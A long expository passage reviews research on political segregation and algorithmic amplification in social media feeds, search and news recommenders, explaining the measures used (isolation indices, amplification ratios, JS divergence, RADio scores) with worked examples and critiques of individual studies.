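One of these studies, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), included people who do not state their politics. It used combined data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that people could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. Separation, measured by the isolation index described in the previous section, was high and rose from each stage to the next.

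They also found a large group of sources with an almost entirely conservative audience and no liberal equivalent. Most of the misinformation that Meta's outside fact-checkers identified was in that group.

### Why links show more separation than domains

González-Bailón and colleagues found much higher separation when they scored each link by its own audience than when they gave all links to the same domain, such as yahoo.com, the same score.

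As with the newspaper sites discussed earlier, a domain's score averages the audiences of everything on it. This averaging is a bigger problem for YouTube, which carries both left-wing and right-wing videos, so its audience looks mixed even if hardly anyone watches both. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* describes a 2025 study by Green and colleagues that found the same pattern on Facebook. Many domains appeared to have moderate audiences, but most of that apparent moderation disappeared when the researchers scored individual links. Their Facebook data covered more than 200,000 stories from 780 domains, according to Political Science Now's *The Science of Your Social Media Sources*.

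Measuring by domain rather than by link can also change whether the feed seems to increase separation. Suppose that half of the links liberals' friends share go to a liberal news site and half to liberal videos on YouTube, while conservatives' friends split their links equally between a conservative site and conservative videos on YouTube. The isolation index is 1 by link, because no link reaches both groups, but 0.5 by domain, because YouTube's audience is half liberal and half conservative.

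Suppose the ranking system favours news sites over YouTube, so that 80% of the links in everyone's feed go to the news sites. The index by link stays at 1, but the index by domain rises to 0.8, even though nobody sees less from the other side than before.

Scoring by link can err in the opposite direction when few people see each link. If every link reached only two people, chosen at random from equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the index would be 0.5 by chance alone. With n viewers per link, the error is 1/n, which is negligible for links that thousands of people see but would matter if someone repeated the analysis with a small panel.

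### Did the ranking separate people?

In a 2023 letter to *Science*, published with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing challenged the claim that ranking had increased separation. He pointed out that González-Bailón and colleagues found the increase when they scored domains, but that scoring by link showed no meaningful overall difference between what people could have seen and what they saw. He suspected that links to domains with mixed audiences ranked lower, as in the YouTube example.

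González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the effect of ranking varied by type of source, which the overall figure did not show. Measured by link, ranking increased separation for news shared by individual users and by pages (the public profiles of organisations and celebrities), but greatly reduced it for news shared in groups. Separation also rose among people with a strong interest in politics. Even in the link data, the set of links with a uniformly conservative audience was larger in what people saw than in what they could have seen.

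Both sides also cited a companion experiment by Guess and colleagues, which compared the ranked feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 users. Messing noted that ranking had reduced the political content people saw from like-minded sources. The reply pointed out that ranking had increased exposure to like-minded sources when posts of all kinds were counted, and that the experiment was not designed to measure separation across the platform.

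The link-level data support Messing on the overall effect, which averages near zero. But the ranking did increase separation for political news from pages, so the average doesn't describe the effect on someone who gets it from pages and never from groups.

An index can also stay unchanged when everyone's diet shifts. In his blog post, Messing observes that the ranking seemed to show both liberals and conservatives more liberal content than their sources had supplied. He suggests that conservative posts broke Facebook's rules more often, or came close enough for the company to demote them. If ranking moves both groups the same distance in the same direction, the difference between them stays the same. Detecting the shift requires comparing each group's feed with what its sources supplied.

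### Scoring what an article says

Link scores still depend on an article's audience, so two copies of the same news agency report can get opposite scores. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the text itself.

Researchers trained a language model on 3,033 articles that human raters had placed on a scale from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). On articles held out for testing, the model's scores correlated at 0.71 with the raters'. The researchers then applied the model to about a million political articles published in 2019 by roughly 100 leading American outlets. Only 30% of the variation in slant was between outlets, and the other 70% was between articles in the same outlet.

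On Facebook, the average article that Republicans clicked on was 0.78 points to the right of the average article that Democrats clicked on. That is 89% of the distance between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article. When Braghieri and colleagues gave every article its outlet's average score instead of its own, the gap shrank by about a third. Differences in subject explain little of the gap, because Republicans and Democrats read differently slanted articles about the same topics.

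Facebook's data did not include party registration, so researchers had to estimate it from the political pages users liked. In a separate panel of web users whose registration was known, a comparable calculation gave a result within 3%.

Republicans and Democrats in the panel read articles 0.52 points apart when they arrived from social media and 0.50 points apart when they started from an outlet's homepage. But among readers of the same outlet, the gap was 0.12 for social media and 0.01 for homepages. Homepage readers differ in which outlets they choose, while social media users also seem to read different articles from the same outlet. The 0.12 gap is only weakly significant, so this contrast needs confirmation.

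### How much is due to friends, ranking and choice

Braghieri and colleagues also found that the articles in people's feeds accounted for 83% of the gap in clicks between Republicans and Democrats. If people had clicked at random on the articles they were shown, the gap would have been only 17% smaller.

They then combined the 2015 study's figures on friendships with sharing data from 2019 to estimate exposure if feeds simply reflected the articles that friends shared. Friends alone would produce at least 60% of the gap in exposure, or roughly half of the gap in clicks. The rest of the exposure gap, about a third of the gap in clicks, comes from ranking, followed pages, groups and anything friends contribute beyond that minimum. The calculation can't separate these sources, and it is rough because friendships may have changed between 2014 and 2019.

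Both studies therefore find that most of the separation exists before anyone decides whether to click. In the 2015 data, what friends shared reduced exposure to opposing news far more than clicking did for liberals, and somewhat more for conservatives. Ranking had a small direct effect in 2015. In 2020, its direct effect was close to zero overall when measured by link, with increases for some sources and decreases for others.

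Users still influence what they see by choosing their friends, pages and groups, though often from Facebook's suggestions. Those choices are harder to observe than clicks, and their effects last longer. Someone who follows a partisan page may receive its posts for years.

The order of the stages is also less clear than when these data were collected, because Facebook now adds recommended posts from sources that users don't follow. Friends' shares are therefore no longer a complete baseline for the feed. A new study would have to include every post the system could have recommended, and outside researchers don't have a list of those.

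### How much of Facebook is political

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), another of the 2020 election studies, measured the whole feed, including family photos and jokes. A Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group's score was the average of its audience's scores. Sources scoring 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those scoring 0.6 or above as conservative, and those in between as neither.

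The median user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. The gap between these figures is better evidence of separation than the 50.4% alone, because in a country with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, unsorted feeds would on average contain about as much opposing as like-minded content. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

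Most of this content had nothing to do with politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%. A like-minded source may be a relative who votes the same way but posts about pets.

A later study, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026), had no access to Facebook's internal data. The researchers recruited 1,115 Americans through a survey company. Participants logged in to an app that collected their age, gender, ethnicity and the pages and groups they followed. The researchers drew a random tenth of these 251,220 sources and downloaded their public posts from 2012 to 2023. They used a language model to classify about 187 million posts in English or Spanish as political or not, and it was 97% accurate on a test of 500 posts.

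After weighting the sample to resemble the population, they found that 18% of the content available to the average user was political. This is a share of everything the sampled sources published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, although they describe it at one point as a share of the feed. The data don't include posts from friends.

The 18% is compatible with the 6.9% that Nyhan and colleagues found in actual feeds. Meta's reports for 2021 and 2022 suggest that followed pages and groups supplied about 35% of feed views. If 18% of those views were political, they would make up about 6% of all feed views. The match is partly luck, because the studies define political content differently and friends post about politics too.

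| Group | Political share of available content |
|---|---|
| All users | 18% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 12% |
| Aged 65 and over | 25% |
| Hispanic | 14% |
| White or Asian | about 20% |

Men's sources also published more political content than women's. The differences by age and ethnicity lasted throughout the period. They are more reliable as group averages than as descriptions of individuals, because a tenth of the sources includes perhaps fifteen or twenty active ones per person.

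Pages and groups that were not about politics supplied 31% of all political posts, nearly twice the share from explicitly political ones (16%). News pages supplied 44%. An analyst who counted only explicitly political pages and groups would therefore miss most of the political content in a person's information diet.

The study's results on political slant are less useful because the main text and appendix contradict each other on both age and gender. The main text describes people aged 18 to 24 as having the most left-leaning content, while the appendix reports that 65% of their partisan content leaned right.

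Zaman and colleagues also estimate that the political share of posts rose by 15.5% in the year after January 2018, when Facebook began to favour posts that start conversations. They conclude that the ranking filtered out non-political posts. But their data include posts regardless of how Facebook ranked them, so the increase is evidence that pages changed what they published, perhaps in response to the new ranking, but weak evidence of what users saw.

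### An experiment with fewer like-minded posts

If like-minded content pushes people apart, showing them less of it should bring them closer together. Nyhan and colleagues tested this with 23,377 users who agreed to take part. For three months from 24 September 2020, Facebook gave a randomly chosen half of the users a feed that ranked everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower.

| Source of content | Normal feed | Changed feed |
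|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Sources that were neither like-minded nor opposing replaced more than half of the lost like-minded content. People with the changed feed also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that had repeatedly shared misinformation. They engaged less with like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw.

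Participants' political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed them after the election on eight outcomes, including hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any outcome, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also found no significant effect in any subgroup they had planned to examine.

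The small amount of politics on Facebook may explain much of this. Participants with the changed feed saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, 92 instead of 143. If 7% of those posts were political, as in the median user's feed, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. The experiment also ran during a presidential campaign, and participants still got news from television, websites and conversation.

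The experiment leaves open whether years of like-minded content had already shaped people's views, and three months might be too short to reverse any such effect. It also does not show what would happen if Facebook increased like-minded content, which the researchers chose not to test for ethical reasons.

Timing is another problem, because Meta temporarily changed its ranking around the election as an emergency measure, partly to limit misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the "normal" feed in the companion experiment on chronological order was therefore not Facebook's usual one. The changes also overlapped with the experiment on like-minded content. They do not invalidate its comparison, because users were assigned to feeds at random and the emergency measures applied to the whole platform. But they make it less certain that the same reduction in like-minded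 content would have had as little effect under Facebook's ordinary ranking.

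## Ranked feeds compared with what the same person would otherwise see

Researchers measure how a ranking system changes someone's information diet by comparing that person's feed with the one they would have had without the ranking. The person's interests and choice of accounts are the same in both feeds, so the difference between the feeds is the distortion due to the algorithm. Facebook used an early version of this method when it compared what people's friends shared with what the feed showed.

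On most platforms, the unranked feed is chronological, showing the newest posts from followed accounts first. Search engines and video sites have no obvious equivalent, so researchers have had to choose other baselines for them.

### Amplification ratios

An **amplification ratio** compares how often a certain kind of post appears in a feed with how often it would appear if the ranking favoured nothing. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, calculate it for a single user:

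a = d / (n × f) − 1

Here n is the number of posts that a group of followed accounts published, d is the number of those that appeared on the user's screen, and f is the fraction of all posts from followed accounts that appeared there.

Suppose the accounts a person follows publish 400 posts in a day, 40 of them by politicians. The feed shows the person 100 of the 400 posts, including 20 by politicians. A neutral selection would have shown a quarter of the politicians' posts, or 10, so their amplification is 20/10 − 1, or 100%. The feed also shows 80 posts by other accounts, where a neutral selection would have shown 90, an amplification of −11%.

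Like the ratios for causes of death, this ratio can be large when the diet has hardly changed. Politicians' share of the feed doubled, from 10% to 20%, but the JS divergence between the two feeds is only 0.014. If a followed account had published a single post and the feed had included it, that account's amplification would have been 300%.

The formula also requires dividing by zero for posts from accounts the person does not follow, since the person would have seen none of them without the algorithm. Comparing two groups of users avoids this problem because some people in the unranked group will follow those accounts.

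### Twitter's users without ranking

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. The paper's amplification ratio is the share of ranked users who saw at least one tweet from a given source, divided by the corresponding share of chronological users, minus 1.

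"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compares the reach of legislators' tweets in ranked and chronological feeds, using 3,634 accounts from seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, with the largest differences in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). The difference in Germany was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

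Every major party had a positive ratio, partly because the ranked timeline included tweets from accounts people did not follow, and perhaps also because it kept people on the site for longer. Dividing one party's reach by another's removes any effect that was equal for both. By that measure, ranking raised the Conservatives' reach relative to their rivals' by 87% in Canada and 30% in the United Kingdom.

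However, Huszár and colleagues found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose a party has two politicians, each of whom reaches 10 of every 100 users without ranking and 20 with it. Each has an amplification of 100%. If the same 10 users saw both politicians before, and two separate groups of 20 see them now, the party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. If instead two separate groups of 10 saw them before, and the same 20 users see both now, the party's reach stays at 20, an amplification of zero. Ranking may therefore have spread right-wing parties' tweets to more people without favouring the typical right-wing politician.

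The results for American news outlets depended on who rated the outlets' politics. With ratings from the company AllSides, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. With ratings from Ad Fontes, amplification was noticeably lower for left-wing outlets (10.5%) than for the other groups, which differed little from one another.

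The chronological group was still exposed to the algorithm indirectly, because its members saw tweets shared by users with ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the two groups more alike, so the true effects were probably larger than those measured. The results describe Twitter in 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X.

### What people say they want to see

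*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares the first ten tweets in a person's ranked timeline with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets were collected from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants answered questions about each tweet without being told which feed it came from.

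Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and participants felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading them.

People may want to see angry tweets, so anger alone is not evidence that the algorithm served them badly. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to what people say they want.

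These answers determined a third feed, the ten tweets that each participant rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. Letting people choose what their feed shows might therefore make their information diet more pleasant but narrower. However, with only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by the algorithm, participants had little chance to pick civil tweets from the other side.

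### X since the 2024 election

Later comparisons on X also found that ranking amplifies right-leaning material. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in place of people to run 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the November 2024 election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personalities, based on census data and a survey of political types. The model read posts and decided whether to like them, open the replies or follow the author.

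Agents that used a language model to imitate people saw more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content in X's ranked "For You" feed than in its chronological "Following" feed. The ranked feed did not significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning agents less of it. Because the agents could follow authors they came across, the ranking may also have affected the chronological feed it was compared with. The language model may also react to posts differently from the people it imitated.

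*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied real feeds that 715 American users shared through a browser extension in September and October 2024. Participants rated the importance of 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model identified the values expressed in each post. Posts from the accounts that participants followed tended to match the participants' values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that ranking amplified did not (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans).

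Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that offend them, and that the algorithm, which gives great weight to replies, then shows them more such posts. Their evidence for this is thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded were replies. A simpler possible explanation is that the algorithm gives everyone more posts expressing tradition and obedience to rules, which were among the values ranking amplified most when the study pooled all participants' feeds. Such posts would clash with Democrats' values more often than with Republicans', even if the algorithm ignored what each person replied to.

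*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that test accounts following a few moderately partisan sources soon received mostly like-minded recommendations. This seems to conflict with the explanation above, but the test accounts did not reply to anything, and the paper compared their feeds with those of politically balanced accounts, not with a chronological feed. An algorithm can show conservatives more conservative posts than it shows other people and still show them posts they like less than those from the accounts they follow.

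X may have changed again since these data were collected. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had cut recommendations of posts that provoke anger to about a tenth, but none of these studies can test his claim.

### TikTok accounts with opposite politics

TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so posts from followed accounts are a poor baseline to compare it with. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared accounts that differed only in their political viewing history. Over 27 weeks before and just after the election, they completed 323 runs with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most of the accounts first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then spent six days watching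 whatever TikTok recommended.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts. Democratic accounts received more content favouring the other side, mainly because they saw more attacks on their own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts. Both percentages cover only videos the researchers could classify, and they had transcripts for only 23% of the different videos recommended.

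This reference cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of what users post. If TikTok users posted more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans, even a random selection of posts would produce such an imbalance. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that likes, views and follower counts did not explain the imbalance, but they say they cannot determine from their data whether the ranking, the supply of posts or something else caused it.

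### YouTube without the user's choices

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) instead kept the algorithm and removed the person's own choices, to see what someone would watch by following recommendations alone.

The study used 125 viewing histories from a Nielsen panel, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules: one always took the top sidebar recommendation, one took a random sidebar recommendation, and one took a random video from the homepage.

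The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's viewing history. When a bot switched from far-right to centrist videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

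Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations have a moderating effect, if any. That is true relative to the person's own viewing, but a different reference could give the opposite result. Suppose a viewer's videos have an average partisan score of 0.20, the recommendations average 0.12, and the typical YouTube user's videos average 0. The recommendations are more moderate than this viewer's choices but more partisan than what the typical user watches.

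The real person's viewing is also an imperfect measure of preference, because YouTube had been recommending videos to that person all along. If those recommendations had encouraged an interest in far-right channels years earlier, this method would count that interest as the viewer's own.

The bots ran in early 2023, so the results do not cover YouTube before it changed its recommendations in 2019. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports experiments on how biased recommendations affect opinions. Participants chose up to five videos in one sitting from recommendations that either favoured the viewpoint of the last video or gave both sides equally. The effect on polarisation was limited, but a single sitting is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

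### Google results shown and followed

Flaxman and colleagues found that readers who reached articles through search were politically far apart, but they could not see the search results those readers were shown. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) includes that information for a group of volunteers. They installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them during the 2018 and 2020 election seasons, and the researchers also recorded which results they followed and what else they visited.

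Each news site had a score from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The partisan gap in the table is the average score for strong Republicans minus that for strong Democrats.

| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results shown | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Results followed | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
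| All browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The gap in the results users followed was 1.7 times the gap in the results Google showed them in 2018, and 2.6 times in 2020. Differences in search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap in what Google showed. Most of the separation for these users therefore came from what they typed and clicked. The percentages for unreliable news are less comparable, because the figure for results shown is the percentage of results pages with at least one unreliable site.

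The figures come from a preprint. The published version has slightly fewer participants, 275 in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University. The data also describe Google as it was in those years, and the study did not compare it with a version without personalisation or ranking. If Google had favoured one side equally for everyone, the partisan gap would not have shown it.

### A newspaper's algorithms and its editors

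When no algorithm chooses what a newspaper's website shows, an editor usually does. Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, used editors' choices as the reference. They took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published in September 2016, each with three further articles recommended by the paper's editors. They then simulated which three articles each of several algorithms would have recommended from a pool of 21,973.

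The table shows the average distance between the recommended articles and the article the reader had open. Higher numbers mean a greater difference in topic or newspaper section.

| Basis of the recommendation | Topic | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Other readers of the same article | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Editors' choice | 91.3 | 0.10 |
| Similarity to the open article | 94.4 | 0.29 |
| Popularity | 95.6 | 0.00 |
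| Similarity to the reader's past articles | 96.2 | 0.23 |
| Random choice | 114.6 | 0.40 |
| Readers with similar histories | 116.0 | 0.37 |

Most algorithms recommended about as varied a mix of topics as the editors, who often recommended articles from the same section. Recommendations based on readers with similar histories were as varied as a random choice.

That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because recommendations can score highly while repeating a person's usual diet. If a football fan opens one article about politics and gets three recommendations about football, the score is high because football is far from politics. Möller and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the recommendations, which avoids much of this problem, and the same algorithm again came first (0.95, compared with 0.81 for the editors). But three recommendations are only part of a person's information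 diet. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined a news app in which many clicks came from outside the recommendation list.

The simulation used articles from only one broadsheet, and it did not measure viewpoint or include feedback over time. Möller and colleagues warn that rare subjects could gradually disappear if an algorithm slightly neglects them and then learns from the resulting clicks.

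### When the reference is itself lopsided

A chronological feed gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts. Suppose a person follows a newspaper that posts 100 times a day and nine friends who each post once. The newspaper fills 92% of the chronological feed. A ranking that gave all ten accounts equal space would cut the newspaper's share to 10%, an amplification of −89%, though few people would call that suppression. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Milli and colleagues report that news outlets lost the most from Twitter's ranking, probably because they post more often than ordinary accounts.

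The effect also matters for policy. Australia's government is moving to make chronological feeds the default, as Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* Under such a rule, accounts could take up more of people's feeds just by posting more.

Past ranking also affects the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts stay in the feed after the ranking is switched off. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) adds that posters learn which messages spread, so ranking gradually changes what everyone can read. If politicians have learned from ranking to write angrier posts, both feeds contain those posts, and the comparison misses that part of the algorithm's influence.

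Even a reference free of such influence would describe only what the person would otherwise have seen, which may differ greatly from the wider world. Suppose sport makes up 90% of the posts from the accounts someone follows and 90% of their ranked feed. The amplification and the distortion due to the algorithm are both zero. But sport made up 15% of the New York Times in the Twitter study by Kulshrestha and colleagues, so the JS divergence between the feed and the newspaper is 0.46 if the only categories are sport and everything else.

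If the algorithm reduced sport to 60%, the ranked feed would diverge from the chronological feed by 0.09, but its divergence from the newspaper would fall to 0.16.

### Who can run these tests

Only a platform can withhold ranking from a random 1% of its users for years, as Twitter did. Outsiders can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, but the extension usually misses what they see in phone apps, and the volunteers may differ from other users. Bots are easier to control but behave less like real users. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023. The code alone does not show what a particular person would see, because the ranking also depends on what the system has learned from users' behaviour.

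Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national regulator a legal right to request some of the missing non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The requests must be for studies of systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and the detailed rules for them took effect in October 2025. Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use a profile of the user, so a European volunteer can collect a second feed for comparison.

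The Act gives researchers access to data but does not let them change anyone's feed. They can do that on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own apps, recommendation systems and moderation services. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers could use these to run experiments on a live network without the company's help. A researcher could randomly assign volunteers to a ranked or a chronological feed, much as Twitter did in 2016. The results would apply to Bluesky's users and posts, and might not hold on TikTok or X.

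## News apps: divergence from a chosen democratic ideal

A news organisation that runs its own app controls both the articles and the system that recommends them, so its editors can decide what mix of news they want readers to see and measure how far the recommendations depart from it. The RADio framework, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues published in 2022 and extended in 2024, expresses five editorial aims as JS divergences. Each divergence measures exposure rather than consumption, because it compares a list of recommended articles with a "context", RADio's term for the reference distribution.

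### Four views of what news is for

The aims come from democratic theory. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argued that different theories of democracy imply different recommenders, because the theories differ on what citizens need to know.

- **Liberal:** Citizens decide for themselves what to read, as long as they know enough to vote. Cat videos and celebrity news are acceptable if they are the reader's own choice, and a filter bubble can be an "expertise bubble" in which a specialist learns more.
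- **Participatory:** Citizens take an active part in politics, and editors should give them the news they need for it. A recommender might nudge someone who reads mostly about celebrities towards politics.
- **Deliberative:** Citizens form their views by weighing up other people's. A recommender can use what it knows about a reader to find opinions that this reader has not yet met.
- **Critical:** News should give a platform to people whom mainstream coverage leaves out, and it may be emotional or provocative.

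Helberger developed the liberal, participatory and deliberative models in detail but only touched on critical theories. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-authored, added the critical model and proposed the five scores that RADio later rewrote. It treats no model as better than another and leaves the choice to each news organisation.

### Five scores and their contexts

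- **Calibration** compares the topics of the recommended articles with those in the user's reading history. A second version compares how difficult the articles are to read.
- **Fragmentation** compares the news stories on one user's list with those on other users' lists.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available articles are.
- **Representation** compares the viewpoints in the recommended articles with those in the available articles.
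- **Alternative Voices** compares the share of minority and majority people mentioned in the recommended articles with their share in the available articles.

The table gives the value that Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider desirable under each model. A dash means that they set no expectation.

| Score | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
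| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

If an app's users have almost no news stories in common, its Fragmentation is high. This is desirable under the liberal model, because it suggests that people are following their own interests, but it is a failure under the participatory and deliberative models, because people who have read about different events have little to discuss. RADio's scores are meant for comparing recommenders, and it sets no numerical limits for "low" and "high" or threshold at which a list becomes diverse.

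For Representation, the democratic model determines the reference itself. Suppose three parties receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the political mentions in the available articles. A reflective target keeps those shares, and an equal target gives each party a third. An inverse target makes the shares inversely proportional to the supply, so the parties get 11%, 22% and 67%. The table shows the distance of three possible lists from each target. Like all RADio scores in this section, the distances are square roots of the JS divergence.

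| Party shares in the list | Reflective target | Equal target | Inverse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 11 / 22 / 67 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |

The inverse target becomes extreme when one viewpoint is rare. If three parties had 60%, 39% and 1% of the mentions in the available articles, the target would give the smallest party 96%. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that a critical recommender should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories, but the target is calculated only from these shares, so an editor must first distinguish marginalised groups from fringe ones.

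### Scoring a three-article list by hand

Using the position weights described earlier, RADio calculates a topic's share of a list as

q(x) = Σ wᵢ (articles on topic x) / Σ wᵢ (all articles), with wᵢ = 1 / position

For three articles, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6. The top article gets 6/11 of the total weight, the middle one 3/11 and the bottom one 2/11. RADio weights the reading history the same way, starting with the most recent article. It leaves the available articles unweighted because they have no order.

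Suppose the list contains a politics article followed by two sports articles, and the last three articles the user read, newest first, were about sports, sports and politics.

| | Politics | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended list | 6/11 = 55% | 5/11 = 45% |
| Reading history | 2/11 = 18% | 9/11 = 82% |
| Midpoint | 4/11 = 36% | 7/11 = 64% |

The list is 0.098 bits from the midpoint and the history is 0.115 bits from it. The JS divergence is the average of the two, 0.107, and the Calibration score is its square root, 0.33. Without the weights, the list and the history would both be one-third politics and two-thirds sport, so the score would be 0. The score would also be 0 with the weights if the politics article moved to the bottom of the list.

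Now replace the politics article with one about health. The list then contains no politics and the history no health, so smoothing comes into play. With q for the list's shares, p for the history's and α for the fraction mixed in, the smoothed shares are

q̃ = (1 − α) q + α p  and  p̃ = (1 − α) p + α q

Setting α to 1% raises politics from 0 to 0.18% of the list and health from 0 to 0.55% of the history. This smoothing lowers the Calibration score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61.

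Fragmentation uses the same weights, with news stories as the categories. Software first groups articles about the same event, so two reports of a storm count as one story. Suppose one user's list covers a budget, a storm and a strike, and another's covers the storm, an election and a cup final. Their Fragmentation is 0.79, although the lists share one story in three. An app's score is the average over pairs of users. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculated the average from a random sample.

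### A distance has no direction

The 2020 scores each had their own formula and scale. Activation, for example, was half the difference between the average emotional strength of the recommended articles and that of the available ones, so a negative value meant the recommended articles were calmer. RADio puts every score on the same scale from 0 to 1, but its scores are distances, so they do not show the direction of the difference.

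Suppose 20% of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to a minority. A recommender whose lists mention no minority people has an Alternative Voices score of 0.33, and so does one that raises their share to 57%. Under the critical model, a high score is desirable, so both would do equally well. The 2020 formula divided the minority's rate of selection by the majority's, which would give 0 for the first recommender and 5.3 for the second.

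Activation has the same problem. Its score should be low under the deliberative model, which favours a calm, rational tone, but a low score only means that the list's tone resembles that of the available articles. If those articles are angry, a calm list scores high. The high topic Calibration expected under the participatory model is just as ambiguous, because a list consisting entirely of celebrity news would score high for someone who reads about politics. Anyone using RADio should therefore publish the shares along with the distance.

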